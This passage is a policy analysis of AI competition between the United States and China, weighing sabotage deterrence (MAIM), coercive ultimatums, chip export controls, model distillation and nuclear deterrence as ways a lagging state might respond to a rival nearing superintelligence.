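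All these attacks took place in a war that had started for other reasons, so they are weak evidence of how Washington would react to a first strike on an American data centre in peacetime. They do offer some evidence of how owners respond, since by September the UAE was considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. If governments elsewhere built them, the vulnerability MAIM depends on would shrink.

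### Would the leader give way?

A threat of sabotage can fail if the leader thinks it is a bluff. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through, and that missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside the normal conduct of states. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials grasp what superintelligence would mean. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. A rival could also show that it is serious by starting with small attacks and escalating.

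A believable threat can fail as well. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state which stops its AI programme under threat loses about as much as one whose programme falls to sabotage, so it may as well continue and hope. The leader's choice is easier to see with some symbols. Let V be the value of superintelligence to the leader, I the further spending it requires, s the chance that sabotage stops it permanently, and D the value of a deal in which both sides hold back. Racing is worth (1 − s)V − I and holding back is worth D, so the threat works only if

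s > 1 − (I + D)/V

If V is 100 and I is 20, and no deal is on offer, sabotage must have more than an 80 percent chance of success to deter the leader. A deal worth 40 lowers that threshold to 40 percent. Rehman and colleagues are therefore largely right about a bare threat to destroy the programme, but a laggard that also offers to restrain itself needs much less ability to do damage. Threatening to hurt the leader in other ways would also help, but it would raise the risk of war.

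Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM can be useful even against a leader that refuses to stop. The leader would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose safer methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for full automation. If it ignored every warning and protected its programme, its rivals would at least know its intentions. That inference is weak, because a company has good reason to protect itself from thieves and other criminals whatever its government is planning.

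### Attacking by mistake

Under MAIM, a state that waits to check its information might lose the chance to act, so Rehman and colleagues worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Arnold adds that each side's fear of being struck first could make both move earlier, as in Root's model.

Hendrycks and Khoja again reply that the danger comes from the race. They think escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and take no cooperative measures. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might go straight to war if it had lost hope of stealing or disrupting the best models. On this view, the ability to carry out limited sabotage gives a desperate government a less drastic option, and an agreed series of steps gives both sides time to negotiate.

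This is the best argument for MAIM, but the early attacks work as a warning only if the leader knows who is behind them. They are safest for the attacker when nobody can trace them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker, because sabotage delays a project whoever is responsible. They are right about the delay, but a leader that does not know who damaged its data centre, or thinks the damage was an accident, does not know whose demands to meet. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises suggest that it might respond more harshly.

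A rival could solve this by admitting to its attacks or describing them privately to the leader. It would then give up the deniability that made the lower steps attractive, and the leader's government would find it harder to back down without looking weak.

### Putting a number on the prediction

Delaney estimates the chance that the prediction comes true by breaking it into three steps, assuming the United States is in the lead. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it acts, counting only attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If China acts, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk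 a world war. The combined chance is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose nearly all its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States refuses to back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

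Delaney gives reasons for not estimating a higher probability at any step. China might remain sceptical about superintelligence, trust its nuclear weapons to protect it, fear retaliation or expect to catch up by copying. American leaders might think backing down would look weak, although they could present it as caution about safety. They would also find it easier to back down if China slowed its own programme too.

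Changing any one figure by ten points changes the result by about four points. Halving any one figure halves the result to roughly 13 percent, while raising the first to 100 percent would raise the result only to 36 percent. But the figures are unlikely to change independently. If China came to expect fierce American resistance, it would be less willing to act. If the second and third figures were both 40 percent, the result would be 11 percent.

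Delaney's 25 percent is the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months and the United States then retreats, though Delaney describes it as the chance of the slowdown alone. The second step already includes the slowdown, so on Delaney's own figures the chance of a slowdown is 42 percent. Also, if Washington held back because it expected sabotage, China would never need to attack. MAIM would then have worked as its inventors hoped, but under Delaney's calculation that outcome is a failure.

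Delaney's 60 percent estimate for Chinese action still looks too high. Covert cyberattacks are plausible, but causing a six-month delay with them would be hard. Stuxnet may have caused almost no delay, and open strikes carry a much higher risk of war. Lowering the estimate to 20 percent and keeping Delaney's other figures gives about an 8 percent chance of a delay followed by American retreat.

To judge whether states should try to make MAIM work, Delaney compares three outcomes: a nuclear war that grows out of sabotage, a joint slowdown by the two powers, and an American race that China does not resist. Suppose the slowdown is worth 100, nuclear war is worth nothing, and the United States backs down 60 percent of the time after Chinese sabotage. If every refusal to back down led to nuclear war, sabotage would be worth 60, and so better than an unresisted race only for someone who valued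 that race at less than 60. If only one refusal in ten led to nuclear war and the race otherwise went on as before, the threshold would rise to about 94.

People who think researchers can't make superintelligence safe without a long pause will see very little value in racing, and may favour MAIM despite the risk of war. Those who expect the safety problems to be manageable, or who dislike the idea of sharing the future with China's government, will see more value in it. Delaney suggests that both groups could support research on verifying agreements, since a pause that neither side can verify gives each a reason to break it first.

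## What pressure short of attack can a state apply?

A state can slow a rival's AI programme without damaging it, through denial or coercion. Denial means refusing to sell the chips, machines or minerals that the programme needs, and it has an effect whether or not the rival agrees to anything. Coercion means threatening some harm unless the rival stops, slows down or shares its work, so it succeeds only if the rival's leaders give way.

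It is hard to use the same measure both to slow a rival and to win a concession from it. If Washington withholds chips to keep China behind, it will not want to resume sales whatever Beijing does, but if it wants a concession, it must be ready to resume them in return. Chinese officials have to guess which Washington intends, and if they think the controls will stay in any case, they will see nothing to gain by conceding.

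### Why it is hard to make a rival stop

A government can obey a deterrent threat by doing nothing, and it never has to admit that the threat mattered. Making a government stop something it is already doing is harder. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that the coercing state often has to begin the punishment and continue it until the target acts. The target's leaders must then publicly reverse a policy and trust the coercing state to end the punishment.

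*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) reports that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on the count. Stronger states in general made their targets change course in only 36 percent of attempts. These figures may slightly understate how well threats work, since states tend to threaten the rivals least willing to yield, but an AI superpower would be one of those rivals.

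Pauly thinks that scholars and officials worry too much about whether threats are believable. The target must also believe that it will escape the harm by complying. The assurance dilemma is that the steps a state takes to strengthen its threat tend to weaken that belief. A simple calculation shows the effect. Let H be the threatened harm and K the cost of complying. Let a be the chance of suffering the harm after refusing, and b the chance of suffering it after complying. The target does better to comply if

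(a − b)H > K

Suppose H is 50, K is 20, a is 80 percent and b is 20 percent. The left side is 30, so the target complies. The coercing state then mobilises its forces to show that it is serious. If this raises a to 95 percent but b to 60 percent, the left side falls to 17.5, and the target refuses even though the threat is more believable.

Pauly gives several reasons why a target may fear being punished even if it complies. It may suspect that the demand is a cover for an attack that is coming anyway. It may also face several demands backed by the same punishment. South Africa's leaders saw no point in yielding over nuclear weapons in the 1980s because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue regardless. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein similarly told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

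The coercing state may also lose control of the punishment, perhaps to an ally or its own legislature. In 2017, for example, the US Congress limited the president's power to lift certain sanctions on Russia. And a target that confesses may reveal something that provokes new demands.

A state applying pressure can reduce its rival's fear that one concession will lead to more demands, or that admitting to a programme will reveal too much. Before the 2015 nuclear agreement, the Obama administration separated its demands on Iran's nuclear programme from its complaints about missiles and foreign policy. In 2003, American and British officials showed Libya what they already knew about its nuclear purchases, so that it would give away little by admitting them. Libya gave up its programme. But any government that Washington asks to give up a strategic programme will remember that eight years later,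 American and British air power helped overthrow Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi.

### American controls on chips and tools

Most of the pressure now in use consists of denying a rival technology. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has often changed the rules. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made weaker versions for China that complied with the rules, and Washington later restricted those as well before loosening its controls. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its much stronger H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). From January 2026, officials judged applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. The conditions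 included proof of adequate supply at home and independent testing in the United States, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

The restrictions of November 2026 close a different route, by which Chinese companies rented chips abroad that they could not import. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, because American officials think that chips leak to China from there (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman,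 2026) points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States itself and use them from abroad.

The controls on chipmaking tools may matter more in the long run. The United States widened them in 2023 to cover more types of equipment and 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. China still cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so its chipmaker SMIC cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) do not expect Chinese replacements for these machines until after 2030.

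Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026 to Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's best chips each have about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so its total output of computing power is about 4 percent of Nvidia's. The report projects that Huawei will remain about four years behind until 2030. If Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips, its output could fall to about 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028.

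### How much computing power does China have?

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, which leaves out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled and rented chips, and estimates that Chinese companies can use the computing power of 2.8 million H100 chips, about an eighth of the world total.

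| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Share | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 36% | The November rule |
| Made in China | 0.90 million | 32% | Controls on tools and memory, but only for future chips |
| Bought legally abroad | 0.46 million | 16% | Nothing, for chips already installed |
| Smuggled | 0.45 million | 16% | Better enforcement, but only for future chips |

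The true total could be anywhere from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Smuggling is especially hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that it reached 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nanos and colleagues calculate that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. By comparison, Huawei's flagship campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia can supply at most 286 megawatts to AI servers, according to Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026). Smuggling may therefore have added more to China's AI computing capacity than this campus has.

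If the November rule cut China off from all the computing power it rents, and China found no replacement, its total computing power would fall by 36 percent. Assuming that total normally doubles every 12 months, the formula for the delay from sabotage gives a setback of almost eight months. An attacker would have to destroy more than seven of 20 equal data centres to do the same damage. The actual effect will probably be smaller, because some data centres will get licences and others will stay under the threshold. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies could use this scattered capacity for very large training runs.

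### China's counter-controls

China's strongest economic lever is its hold on critical minerals. In late September 2025, Washington's Affiliates Rule extended US trade restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October, China announced controls on rare earths that applied worldwide. Within weeks the two governments made a deal. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, Washington would suspend its rule until 9 November 2026, and China would suspend the October controls and issue general licences for American users of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite.

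This was successful coercion, and it met Pauly's conditions unusually well. Each side wanted the other to withdraw specific, recent measures. Each could quickly see whether the other had done so, and could restore its own measures if not. Neither asked the other to slow its AI research, which would have been a much larger demand and much harder to check.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites or apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk reported in October that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

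These controls would do little to slow American laboratories, which are ahead and do not depend on Chinese models. They would matter more to other countries that want to run Chinese systems on their own servers. They also give Beijing a legal basis for retaliation, which it may want. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that American officials were preparing for a Chinese response to the November chip rule, which they announced the week Trump was due to visit China.

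### Do the controls buy time?

Supporters of the American controls say the controls are widening the gap in hardware. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, projects that even under deliberately generous assumptions, including 4 million Huawei AI chips in 2027, the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. The former official David Feith argues in a Hudson Institute paper that Nvidia's best chips, now five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

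Critics reply that scarcity has pushed China to build its own industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that Chinese chip production has grown as American controls have tightened, and that Chinese developers have found ways to do more with less computing power. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise by 60 percent to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese-made chips to supply 90 percent of the country's AI accelerator market.

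Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market is a poor measure of whether China has enough chips, because a country that could import nothing would buy all its chips at home, however few there were. Beijing has also obstructed Nvidia's sales, so Chinese companies might have bought more domestic chips even without American controls. The evidence that the controls reduce China's computing power is much stronger than the evidence that domestic chips have made up for the loss.

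It is less clear that the controls have slowed Chinese AI itself. Huawei is about four years behind in chips, yet the best Chinese models are probably only four to seven months behind. Rented and smuggled chips help explain the difference, as do more efficient methods and what Chinese companies learn from American models. If the November rule works, the gap in models may widen toward the gap in chips.

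This also worries critics who think the controls make war more likely. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that Washington has turned a commercial contest into a winner-take-all race to AGI, and that neither government would let the other get there without responding. The bargaining model supports part of this, since it finds a lasting loss of power more dangerous than a temporary one, and the controls are meant to keep China from catching up. American officials have not used calming language either. The Commerce Department's export control bureau announced the November rule as one about "American Super Intelligence Technology" (BIS 2026). There is little direct evidence that the controls have frightened China's leaders rather than annoyed them. But to gain time without adding to Beijing's fear, Washington would have to tell Beijing what the controls are for and what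 would end them, which it has not done.

### Taiwan's chip factories

China could also put pressure on Taiwan. The Cairo Review warns that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing AGI with Taiwanese chips, it might act against the island in ways it would not otherwise consider. A partial blockade or inspections of cargo at sea could interrupt TSMC's exports without an invasion.

An interruption in chip supply would not stop the leader from using the chips it already has. If its computing power normally doubles every year, a complete halt in supply would leave it after 12 months with half of what it had expected. Such a halt would seriously delay a project two years from AGI but hardly affect one three months away.

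It also would not put China ahead. On ChinaTalk's figures, the rest of the world has about 17 million H100-equivalents to China's 2.8 million, and Huawei's production for 2026 adds at most about 750,000. If everyone else stopped getting chips and Huawei continued at that rate, China would need about 19 years to catch up. Huawei would no doubt expand, but China would also lose its own foreign supply, which accounts for about two thirds of the computing power it uses today.

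Threatening Taiwan would be a poor way for China to pressure the United States into pausing AI research. China claims the island for reasons unrelated to AI, so American leaders could not expect a pause to remove the danger to Taiwan. They might also see a limited blockade as the start of an invasion.

### Nuclear threats

A nuclear attack would do enormous harm at once, but few people would believe a threat to launch one over a training run. The government making the threat would be risking its own destruction to prevent a danger that might never appear. Fuhrmann's evidence on military threats is consistent with this, since nuclear-armed states were no better than others at making a rival change course.

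The laggard could make its threat more believable by putting its forces on alert, because a crisis could then escalate into war even if nobody wanted one. But the leader might interpret the alert as preparation for an attack and try to strike first. The leader would also have reason to doubt that backing down would make it safe, as in the mobilisation example.

A more promising approach is for the laggard to warn that it would treat any attempt to disable its nuclear forces as the start of a nuclear war, rather than demand that the leader stop building AGI. The leader could comply by leaving those forces alone, and its companies could continue developing AGI. If Fearon is right that both powers will remain vulnerable to nuclear attack, the warning would still be credible after AGI arrives. However, it would not protect the laggard from economic decline or from an accident in the leader's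 laboratories.

### An ultimatum from the state that is behind

Suppose a state six months behind its rival in AI learns that the rival's largest AI company is about to let AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. The lagging state privately delivers an ultimatum with a 30-day deadline.

| Part | Terms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Stop fully automated AI research for six months; ordinary AI services may continue | The leader could move the work to smaller sites |
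| Check | Inspectors from a neutral country visit the largest data centres and examine records of how the chips are used | They may miss hidden work or raise false alarms |
| Threat | An end to exports of critical minerals | The harm comes slowly |
| Promise | The laggard pauses too, admits the same inspectors and keeps the minerals flowing | The laggard could make another threat later |

The offer to pause together is essential. Suppose the leader would lose 50 units of value from an embargo and 40 from stopping alone, because it would give up its whole lead. A joint pause preserves the lead, and the leader would lose only 20. If the leader sees an 80 percent chance of an embargo after refusing and a 20 percent chance after complying, then complying reduces its expected loss from an embargo by 30. The leader would therefore reject a demand to stop alone but accept a joint pause.

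False alarms from inspections could undo this even if both governments were sincere. If each month of inspections carries a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in six months is 47 percent. If the laggard responded to every alarm with an embargo, avoiding the threat would be worth only about 17 to the leader, which would then refuse the joint pause too. If the laggard promised to ask for an explanation before acting, and this cut the chance of a mistaken embargo to 2 percent a month, the chance over six months would fall to about 11 percent and the leader would again have reason to comply.

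The laggard can also use some of Pauly's other remedies. It should leave tariffs and territorial disputes out of the ultimatum, and make sure that its own ministries and armed forces will respect the deal. It could show the leader what it already knows about the project, as the Americans and British did with Libya, but this might reveal how it found out and allow the leader to expel its spies. It could also deposit a large sum with a third country as a guarantee, but it might later persuade that country to freeze the money. In September 2023 Iran released five American detainees in return for access to $6 billion held in Qatar, but after Hamas attacked Israel the following month, Washington got Qatar to freeze the money again.

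The most likely reason for the ultimatum to fail is still that the leader doubts the laggard's promise. When the six months are over, the laggard will be as far behind as before, just as frightened, and aware that its threat worked. The leader can expect another demand, perhaps a larger one, and its companies will argue for refusing now, while it is still ahead. The laggard could reduce this fear by offering to negotiate a permanent arrangement during the pause, but it cannot prove that it would accept one.

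If the leader refuses, the laggard has to impose the embargo or back down. An embargo would hurt the leader's factories over the following months, but the AI company could continue its research because its chips are already installed. The laggard would then have used its strongest economic threat without stopping the work, and would have to choose between accepting the result and taking more violent measures.

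## When would a state accept second place?

A government whose threats have failed can still decide not to attack. It is most likely to accept second place if it expects the gap to be small or brief, thinks it can survive the gap, or sees no affordable way to prevent it. One comparison covers all these cases. Let L be what the state expects to lose by coming second, q the chance that resisting would prevent the loss, and C the expected cost of resisting. The state does better to accept if

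qL < C

Suppose a state loses 8 units of value for each year it is behind, and its best plan for stopping the leader would use up 15 units and has a 25 percent chance of working. If the gap will last five years, the total loss L is 40 and the plan would save 10 units on average. That is less than the 15 it would use up, so the state should accept second place. If the gap will last ten years, L is 80 and the plan would save 20 units on average, so it is worth trying.

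The example assumes that losses build up steadily, but a gap of a few months could do more harm than one of ten years if the leader used the shorter gap to disarm its rival. A state can reduce L by copying the leader, relying on nuclear weapons, or getting good terms.

### Letting the rival go first

A fast follower lets its rival pay for the discoveries, then copies them, steals them or puts them to use more quickly. The pseudonymous writer Gwern asks supporters of an American race what they would do after reaching AGI a year or two before China, when rivals would know that AGI was possible and could borrow, steal or imitate the American version. An article in Lawfare likewise argues that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, because knowledge about AI leaks easily.

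If followers can stay close behind the leader, they have little reason to attack. Delaney, writing for IAPS, notes that the leader may never open a large gap if a laggard can still steal its models well after AI has begun to automate AI research. Automation might even help the thief. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Parker Whitfill imagines that OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, which then trains GPT-8. A follower that stole GPT-8 could use it to train GPT-9 without having paid to train the earlier models.

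The obvious reply is that OpenAI could keep GPT-8 to itself and sell weaker or narrower products. A follower that learns only from released models trails the leader by

h + c

where h is how long the leader keeps a new model in-house and c is how long copying takes. If h is two months and c is three, the follower is five months behind. If the leader starts holding models back for a year, the lag grows to 15 months. And if automation has made the leader's research 1.7 times faster, those 15 months are worth about 25 at the old pace. Fast following is therefore least dependable at the stage when the laggard would need it most, unless its spies can reach the unreleased models.

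Even a perfect copy of the leader's model would not make the two sides equal, because the follower would still need chips to run it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that tighter export controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry. American companies could then run about 11 copies of a model for every Chinese copy. That advantage would matter more for research that millions of AI agents could share than for a task that needs only a few copies, such as checking a military network for weaknesses.

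### How much does copying explain?

Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, gives the best current evidence on fast following. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. Reuters found the project in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents. The review suggests that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026)).

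Military researchers use the technique too. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) cites an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that some of these researchers had trained Chinese defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. It says the companies extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Many requests went through intermediaries that hid their origin. The agencies advised American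 companies to share information about such campaigns and to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

Distillation is legal and common, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors. When American officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, including better engineering, algorithms and data.

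The published evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Billions of tokens could be a small share of the training data. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on nearly 15 trillion, so even ten billion would be less than a tenth of one percent. But a small share could still matter, since a few thousand well-chosen answers can teach a model a useful skill. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 seven months after the original R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions, but not for the R1 that surprised Washington in January 2025.

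Everyone giving an estimate also has an interest in the answer. Anthropic sells the models that Chinese companies copy, and it attributes those companies' progress to distillation and loopholes in the export controls as well as to talent. The evidence supports, at most, the claim that copying helps a great deal but does not fully explain their progress. American companies are now blocking this copying, but Washington restricted rented chips in the same month. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

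Beijing's willingness to come second depends more on whether it can keep copying American models than on how much of its progress copying explains. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing the loopholes, and that a large lead would make safety talks with China more productive. It might, but ending the copying would also remove one of China's main reasons for being content to follow.

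### Fearon's case for nuclear weapons

A state that can't catch up may still be safe if it has nuclear weapons. Fearon makes the fullest case for this in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues.

Until 1945, a state usually had to defeat its enemy's armed forces before it could inflict the worst harm on the enemy's population. A nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities even while losing on the battlefield, so size and wealth matter much less. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States, despite its huge advantages, has not been able to make North Korea stop building them.

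Fearon compares contests between states before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. An economic boom driven by AGI would make the leading state stronger, but wouldn't help it much in a nuclear crisis.

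AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence only if it gave its owner either a dependable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. In a disarming strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of machines and people would all have to work as planned, in an operation that nobody could test beforehand.

Some illustrative numbers show how demanding this is. Suppose the defender has 300 weapons in separate places, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. On average three survive, and the chance that none does is

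0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or 5 percent. If the attacker improves its odds to 99.9 percent for each weapon, there is still about a one in four chance that at least one survives. The sum treats each failure as independent, which is unrealistic. A single flaw in the attacker's software might hide a whole class of launchers, and the attacker would find out when they fired. Fearon can't see how even AGI could reliably estimate the odds.

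The defender can also make the problem harder by building decoys and choosing its movements at random, since no intelligence can predict a random choice it cannot observe. Cyberattacks on the defender's communications would probably work only for a time, so the attacker would have to follow them with physical destruction. States already keep much of their nuclear command equipment off outside networks, and could isolate it more rigorously. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom Fearon cites, argues that combining all the necessary sensor data may be beyond any computer.

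Fearon considers a perfect defence even less likely. An attacker can use missiles that change course, add cheap decoys, or deliver its weapons without missiles. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worried about American missile defence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment mentioned American discussions of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

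If neither is achievable, the leader can't safely conquer a nuclear state and has limited power to coerce one. AGI might provide new ways to hurt the other country's people, but the two countries can already do that to each other.

Fearon allows one large exception, an AGI that could control people's minds. But he objects to debating an AGI that can do anything the laws of physics permit. If such an AGI were coming, the rational policy would be to destroy AI research everywhere. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

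### Could superintelligence wear the deterrent down?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, mostly agree with Fearon. They point out that the American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington struggles to make Moscow do what it wants. They expect nuclear forces to survive because defenders will respond to each improvement in detection, often with simple measures such as netting over roads, which a state can use without having the best AI.

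Their main reservation, which Winter-Levy explained to 80,000 Hours, is that AI progress may become military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times very good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Navy was never good enough at it for a disarming strike, but the Soviets were slow to adapt. Much faster progress could leave a state more vulnerable before it adapts.

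The laggard might not notice the leader gaining an advantage by using AI to make better sense of data it already collected, because nothing visible would change. By contrast, the laggard would see the leader filling an ocean with sensors or building a vast missile shield, and would have time to respond.

Some countermeasures also take far longer than netting. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade, and the first Columbia-class submarine will have taken 11 years to build. The United States keeps a larger share of its warheads at sea than Russia or China does and has no mobile launchers on land. If better sensors threatened submarines first, the United States might therefore find second place harder to accept than China would.

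Govind Pimpale challenges Fearon most directly in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), arguing that a disarming strike has been unaffordable rather than impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side firing missiles can always overwhelm the defence. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the leader's costs for military hardware tenfold while the laggard's costs stayed the same. The leader could then afford large networks of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors.

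The figures given for this are too small to support the argument. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, but Pimpale's example of a reversal uses a $100,000 interceptor, which would require a hundredfold cut. Pimpale also uses the accounts of two space-launch companies to show that research and overheads, the work that AI could do, make up 49 to 69 percent of their spending. Even if AI did all of that work for free, a tenfold saving would require production costs to fall by at least two thirds as well. Pimpale does expect larger savings in defence, where paperwork and security clearances add to costs.

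The lagging state's costs would stay the same only if it gained nothing from AI. A country half a year behind would soon be building cheaper missiles and decoys of its own. The danger Pimpale describes therefore depends on a gap much larger than today's, and a successful fast follower would be largely protected from it. The two ways of living with second place support each other, because a state that could no longer copy the leader would have to worry more about its submarines.

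Scholars of nuclear strategy also disagree about how much retaliation is enough to deter. Some think losing a few cities is so terrible that an attacker gains nothing useful by destroying 90 percent of the enemy's weapons if the rest could still do that much damage. Others think losing two cities is very different from losing 20, so destroying only some of the weapons is still useful, and American policy has long reflected this view. If the second view is right, AI could strengthen the leading state's threats long before it made a strike that destroyed all of the enemy's weapons possible.

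A laggard's defences against a strike are dangerous even if the strike is imaginary. It might build more warheads, or let commanders of mobile launchers fire without orders from the capital. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that more countries might adopt "dead hand" systems, which launch automatically unless someone stops them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that fear of a disarming strike would push states towards hair-trigger alert and make them take ambiguous warnings seriously. Horowitz (2026), in the *Texas National Security Review*, finds that states are less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation if they are confident that they could retaliate. The leader therefore also benefits from a laggard's confidence in its forces.

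Fearon's argument is convincing for the next few years, and the defender has the easier task for longer than that, though nobody can say how much longer if AI research becomes fully automated. Pimpale observes that sabotage would help the lagging state only before the gap became overwhelming. A government that relies on its nuclear weapons may therefore have to give up its other options, including sabotage, before it knows whether the weapons will keep working.

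### What nuclear weapons do not protect

A nuclear state can still lose a good deal by accepting second place. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would upset the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let the leader subdue others while nuclear deterrence remained in place. If China gained subnuclear dominance, Goldstein and Salib write, the American arsenal would still deter an invasion of American territory, but Washington could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The leader could expect to win most proxy wars and might start more of them.

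Fearon too thinks the first army to use AGI well might take marginal territory from a nuclear-armed opponent. But he expects AGI to favour defenders overall, because attacking troops have to cross open ground under more accurate fire.

Coming second would matter most in the dispute over Taiwan. China might have to give up hope of taking the island if it came second, and the United States might be unable to defend the island if China came first. By Fearon's reasoning, each would weigh Taiwan's value to it against the risk of nuclear war, and Beijing may well value the island more. Nuclear weapons limit how much either country could lose by coming second (L), but that limit could still be high for a Chinese leader who regards Taiwan as part of China.

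### Britain makes room for the United States

Great powers have accepted a rival's rise before, as Britain did with the United States. By the 1890s American industry had overtaken Britain's. In 1895 the United States demanded that Britain submit a border dispute between British Guiana and Venezuela to arbitration, and President Grover Cleveland hinted at war. Britain agreed, and the tribunal eventually awarded Britain most of the land. In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to share control of a canal across Central America. Two years later a British judge sided with the Americans over Alaska's border, which infuriated Canada. The Royal Navy then reduced its presence in American waters.

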